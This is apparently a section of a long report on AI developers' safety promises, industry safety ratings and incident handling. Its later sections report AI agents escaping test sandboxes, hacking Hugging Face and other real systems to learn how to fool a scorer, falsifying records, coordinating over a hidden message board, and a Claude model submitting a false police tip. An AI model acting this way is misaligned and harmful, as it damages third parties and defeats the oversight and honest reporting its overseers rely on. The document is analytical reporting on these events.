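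The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes a 2023 footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was that "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, so that a rival only had to be about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

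Anthropic also loosened some smaller promises. In October 2024 it changed one of the triggers for a full round of testing from three months of model improvements to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model for the first time. Anthropic recorded all these changes in the policy's changelog and gave reasons for them. For the last one, it argued that the weapons danger it had in mind came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and much less from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be correct, but changing the standard days before applying it invites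 suspicion.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. In it, Anthropic sets out the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For instance, protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states became a recommendation to everyone instead of a promise by Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said the biggest change was the retreat from implied promises to pause.

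### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic makes a version of the reckless-rival argument. It says the danger to the public depends on what all the developers do, so a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe than if it had carried on. If one developer stopped to build better safeguards and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it much of its influence.

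This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. A company will probably lose its place at the front if it stops for two years but may lose very little if it stops for two months, and in one of the race models described earlier, its rivals would partly slow down too. The argument also assumes that Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part, whereas critics think it mostly makes the race faster.

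Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It has made no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind or ahead, which is when the public would most need one.

The main objection to the change is that a promise gave no assurance in the first place if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. A promise to be careful is only needed for times when caution puts the company at a disadvantage. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, or cited it as proof that the industry could regulate itself, was relying on it to hold when competitors pressed ahead.

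Anthropic can answer that it had not yet had to act on the promise. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it revised the promise publicly and in advance. That is much better than ignoring the promise in a crisis. But it also means that Anthropic gave up the commitment because of a forecast about other companies, before its willingness to pause had been tested.

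Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund take this reason seriously, and they are probably right to. But it is an uncomfortable defence, because accepting it means admitting that business interests might distort the company's judgement of danger, and Anthropic still makes that judgement under the new policy.

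### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but liked it more after reading it closely. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry that publishing a report admitting high risk and going ahead anyway may not. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

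They compare three options the company had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will follow.

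That seems right as advice for February 2026, but it does not excuse Anthropic's conduct over the previous two and a half years. Williams and Freund themselves observe that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. This is a better criticism than saying that Anthropic broke a promise. No one has shown that Anthropic trained a model in open defiance of its policy, but it benefited from a reputation based on a stronger promise than the one it had made.

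The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A separate roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

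So far Anthropic has met several of those goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for Anthropic's rewards for finding such weaknesses. The promise was specific, with a date and a test, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been kept. Williams and Freund identify this self-assessment as the weakness in the whole arrangement.

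The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, as the current one, which makes five versions in less than five months, too many for most outsiders to follow. Some of the changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on new thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

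### Other developers' exceptions for rivals

Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors, and the frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 included similar conditions.

| Developer and date | What a competitor's conduct changes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
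| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its strictest limit applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is harder to show once a rival's model can do the same |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if close competitors all have strong safeguards |

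OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's exception is much looser, since almost any difference between companies could justify it. Meta's does not look like an exception because it is part of the definition of danger, which depends on a model being unique. If two companies each have a model that could help to build the same weapon, neither model meets that definition.

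Each clause looks sensible on its own, because a safeguard on one model achieves less if criminals can use another model without it. But together the clauses let one careless company give all the others a reason to relax their promises, much as one unsafe player changed the best move for the others in the race experiment. Outsiders could rarely tell whether a company had used its exception honestly, because rivals seldom disclose how good their safeguards are.

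### Amodei's training delay

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also suspended the general release of new frontier models.

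The delay covers pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

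Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the forecast rests on many guesses about how AI will speed up its own development. But even if the true figure were several times larger, it would still be well short of six weeks.

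Amodei also made a perhaps more important promise that Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can therefore end it without breaking its word.

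Some critics found these promises feeble. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down only slightly, to 85 km/h.

The size of the effect matters less for judging Anthropic's credibility than how much the company sacrificed and whether anyone can check it. The sacrifice is hard to measure. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is substantial if it lasts, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect it to lose much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks refining them anyway. Someone could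 check this with Anthropic's computing records, but readers of Amodei's essay don't have access to them.

The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic will never slow down alone. It also undercuts part of the company's reasoning in February, since Anthropic evidently thinks it can stop for six weeks without letting less careful rivals shape the future. But the delay does not replace the old promise. The pause commitment was supposed to let outsiders know in advance when Anthropic would stop, whereas Anthropic decided on this delay privately and announced it later. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it will judge that progress itself.

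Amodei (2026) offers one general assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he believes that AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a vague promise in the sense used here, because it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. He also claims that the company has often given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is less flattering in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

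### Military use

Several developers have also withdrawn limits on military work. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" until January 2024, when the company removed those words in a rewrite it said would make the rules clearer. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. By December it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones.

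After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis helped write the announcement, which cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Meta's terms for its Llama models ruled out military uses, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

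Each of these companies changed its rules before or as it took the work, so none broke a promise in the strict sense. Selling AI to a democratic country's army is also not reckless in itself, and many people would think less of a company that refused. The reversals still affect trust because Google's promise in particular was clear, had no stated expiry date, and had helped to calm its staff. An employee who stayed at Google in 2018 because of that promise had good reason to feel misled seven years later, when Google dropped the promise for a reason that any company could give at any time.

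Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 is evidence on the other side. It had never refused military work in general and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they wanted neither, but that a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces used what they had bought. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company would not give way. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

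Anthropic had therefore kept to a limit when doing so clearly hurt the company, which is the test Sarah Kreps proposed for public benefit companies. The government announced the penalties itself, so outsiders did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of them. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers and new users, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment that same week. Its executives kept one promise under pressure from a government and abandoned another because of pressure they expected from competitors, so neither episode alone is a good guide to their character. One difference is that a company loses a customer by refusing a particular use, but might fall behind its competitors by pausing. Another is that the military limits were narrow and clear enough for both sides to know exactly what they were arguing about.

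OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and said the agreement included limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, OpenAI got the same protection without the dispute, but the public has seen only part of the contract's terms. Google later signed a Pentagon contract that, according to Alex Turner's testimony, contained no such restrictions.

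### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a new set of promises in Paris, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch government's website lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

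The developers' firmest promise is to build emergency shutdown methods for models within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the White House commitments and matters because some of the worst recent incidents involved models that the public could not use. The developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

Other parts of the declaration are much weaker. The developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could sign this without changing anything. The developers merely "recognize the importance" of good practice in real-time monitoring and in protecting internal researchers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group,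 complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them, and let the public verify the results. The Paris Call fits its signatories somewhat better than the White House commitments did, because it gives governments and developers separate duties. On verification, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, the next researchers to score these companies will have far more evidence than press releases and blog posts provide.

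The Paris signatories set no date for the repository or for anything else. xAI had a three-month deadline in 2025, so anyone could see that it was late. A company that signed in Paris and has done nothing by 2028 can still say that it is working on its commitments.

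## Independent ratings of AI companies

Wang and colleagues scored companies on one set of promises to the White House. Two broader ratings help show whether some developers behave worse than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, counts the facts companies disclose about their main models.

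### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

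Most of the evidence was public, including system cards, news reports and scores on standard safety tests. The institute also sent the companies 35 questions about matters they seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing policies and their financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered.

Seven outside researchers and policy specialists then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

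| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | Both times |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | Both times |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | July only |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | Neither time |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | December only |
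| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | Neither time |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | Did not answer in July |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, a negligible change. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much larger, and the top three companies scored well above the rest in both editions.

### xAI's fall and Meta's rise

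xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure for deciding what happens to a release when a model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds. xAI also failed on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. But it had already failed that domain in December, so its lower overall grade owes more to governance, where it went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D.

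xAI answered a request for comment on the December grades with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated reply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities".

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had tested its models more, internally and with outsiders, and its new safety framework explained in more detail how serious harm might occur. It also offered rewards to people who found flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. Reviewers thought its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. They marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which they thought undercut a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

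The changes in rank make the changes in score look larger than they were. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a gain of 0.22 was enough to move Meta up two places. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points and xAI lost 0.52, but DeepSeek started lower in the ranking and had fewer places to fall. The institute had also changed the test slightly. It added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and two of the eight earlier reviewers left and one new reviewer joined.

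### Failings the leaders share

Existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Evan Hubinger has likewise admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nobody else has an adequate plan either, so a low grade here means that a company is building the technology without a known solution.

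Other failings were nearly universal. No company had run a controlled experiment on its flagship model to measure how much it would help people do serious harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pause commitments. These companies have very different leaders, so their shared failings support the view that incentives are largely to blame.

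The differences between companies are harder to explain by competition. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and four of the nine companies had no safety framework. Publishing either costs little compared with training a model, and would hardly make a company lose to its competitors.

The finding most relevant to trust is that leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from their companies' conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers contrasted Demis Hassabis's public statements as head of Google DeepMind with Google's political record, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also noted that Elon Musk had personally supported a California safety bill while xAI stayed silent on most policy questions. This shows that a leader's public statements are a poor guide to what the company will do. It is much weaker evidence that leaders lied,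 because Hassabis, for example, may have meant what he said and lost the argument inside Google.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 cover how people use the model and how the company enforces its rules.

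Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They then showed each company its draft score and let it correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

IBM came first with 95 points, followed by two smaller companies, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The average was 41. The table shows the eight companies that appear in both ratings.

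| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

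The average had fallen from 58 the year before, though the comparison is rough because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Individual cases are better evidence that companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. Meta did not release a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Among the six companies that every edition has covered, Meta and OpenAI went from being the most open in 2023 to the least open in 2025.

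Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. If so, companies have a poor excuse for secrecy when they say that any company would have done the same. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for this information than people using a free chat app. IBM also spent only about $10 million on the model it described, so it probably had less to hide from competitors.

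The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, make a fairer comparison. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The companies still have some choice within that range. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, and scored 11 points higher.

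### Where the two ratings agree

Among the eight companies that both ratings cover, Anthropic ranks first in each, and OpenAI and Google take the next two places. xAI and Mistral are in the bottom three in each. The rank correlation between the two ratings is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship.

DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth for transparency but seventh for safety. It publishes its model's weights and a good deal about how it built the model, which earns it points from Wan and colleagues. But it discloses very little about safety, and the Future of Life Institute marks it down heavily for having published no safety framework.

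The agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate evidence. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that has a large policy team and publishes a lot will tend to do well in each.

### How far to trust the grades

As with the White House scores, a low grade may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor practice, as the institute acknowledges. The survey worsens this problem because answering it is one of the 37 indicators. In both editions, five companies answered, and they took the top five places. xAI and Meta, which changed places in the ranking, were the only two whose participation changed. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, but some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may reflect only whether they answered the survey.

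The Transparency Index has a similar problem. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers had to prepare averaged 25. Anthropic was one of those six, so the method probably doesn't explain its lead over Google and OpenAI. However, the researchers used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to help find evidence about those six companies. They checked everything it found, but it would have been better to use a tool from a company they were not rating.

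The reviewers for the AI Safety Index looked beyond written policies and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies. But the reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked, which made some results uneven. Most of the companies now seek military work, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, citing a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei has said he does not know how the military used the system.

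Readers cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two Cs produce the same average as an A and an F, but an A and an F would suggest that the evidence was unclear. Small differences in score can also depend on a single reviewer. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, enough to restore OpenAI's C+.

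The publisher is not neutral about AI risk either. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and its chair, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, warned when the July results were released that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the institute's concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a proposal that a company could reject in good faith.

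This outlook probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank, though it can affect the ranking too, since a company can earn credit when its leaders talk openly about extreme risks. There is no sign that the institute favours its supporters. Musk was an early one, and his company received a failing grade.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add safety controls that suit their own needs. It also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. The first complaint has some merit, because one indicator concerns preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the survey without closing its models, and its low transparency score was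 for Medium 3, a closed model.

### Rankings and honesty

Neither rating measures whether companies tell the truth. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify individual claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. A company that published a detailed but false account of its safety tests could therefore outrank one that published nothing. Wan and colleagues likewise give points for disclosing specific information, and mostly cannot check it against a company's internal records. Anthropic's first place is good evidence that it discloses more than its main competitors and has more complete policies, but not that its executives are more honest.

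Ratings can also put companies that disclose problems at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute then publicly advised OpenAI to assess risks before wide internal use. It gave no other company that advice, although the others had not disclosed whether they did any better. OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, so its candour may not have done it much harm this time.

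## How companies handled serious incidents

A company can largely choose what to tell the people who rate it, but it has less choice after a serious incident, because the people it harmed can give their own account. Readers can compare incidents more easily by asking whether the company had warning, how soon it told those affected, how complete its account was, and what it changed afterwards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

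In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

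OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or how much it mattered.

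Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an AI system had got into some of its internal data and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later one of OpenAI's own alerts went off. On 20 July the company realised that its agents were the attackers, and it announced this on 21 July.

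OpenAI took more than a week to discover the incident, then told the victim and the public within about a day. The delay in discovering it counts against OpenAI's ability more than its integrity.

OpenAI's first account was partly wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, and that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on solving it. Outside investigators later found a different main motive. OpenAI also left out the warnings of May and June. Its staff described the events of May at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published a 37-page report on 26 August. In the report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it admitted fault more plainly, writing that they "should have". Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the researchers gave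 the agents, and that Hugging Face's report contains more technical evidence.

OpenAI says it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since a model that refuses reveals little about its abilities. But it does not justify leaving the models' written reasoning unmonitored, because monitoring does not make an agent less capable. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

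After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its most capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have stopped the test if it had been in place in June.

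### What METR could investigate

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

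Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved their results.

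The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR examined, although only on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, while others noted that it was outside their task and joined anyway.

METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did. It contains much less about OpenAI's managers, because the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour in a period that OpenAI chose. The subjects Greenblatt lists as out of scope include the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm what was in it. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which California is suing over the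 attack.

### Claude's actions on real websites

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised three organisations' systems. The models had been doing hacking exercises run with an outside company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the exercises connected to the internet.

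Anthropic published these findings on 30 July, a week after it began looking. In September it disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which it had initially missed and later found while gathering records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had called the break-ins closer to operational failures, and said that Claude seemed to have mistaken its targets for part of a simulation. By September it believed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In the worst case, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based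 only on what Claude said it believed. The error in the first account made the models look better, but Anthropic found it and published the correction itself.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, some members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information they asked for. They also pointed out that the earliest break-in then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case strengthens that criticism, since Anthropic did not find it until August.

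On 9 October Anthropic described a milder group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified all of the agencies.

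The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

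The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

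The delay was much longer than OpenAI's, though the harm was far smaller. How badly it reflects on Anthropic depends on when the company found the tip. If it found the tip in October, it was slow to look, but it would be worse if it had known since August and was slow to tell the police. The outcome was also lucky, because a spam filter outside Anthropic's control kept the tip from detectives.

The people who designed the exercise arguably made a bigger mistake than the model did. They told the model to perform tasks on random live pages, many of which would contain forms, so a false submission was fairly easy to foresee. Anthropic's decision not to name the organisations involved is easier to defend, because some had asked it not to and the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. But the decision also means outsiders mostly have to take the word "minimal" on trust.

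Anthropic had begun making changes before this report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved teams to security work and let them return to their old jobs only after they had met set criteria. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. That would have prevented the false tip, but it also makes the tests less realistic.

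### Grok's posts and images

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people in public on the social network X, so its failures are usually visible at once. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI had been warned. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and promised stricter review of such changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, by xAI's own account, a faulty update was live for 16 hours.

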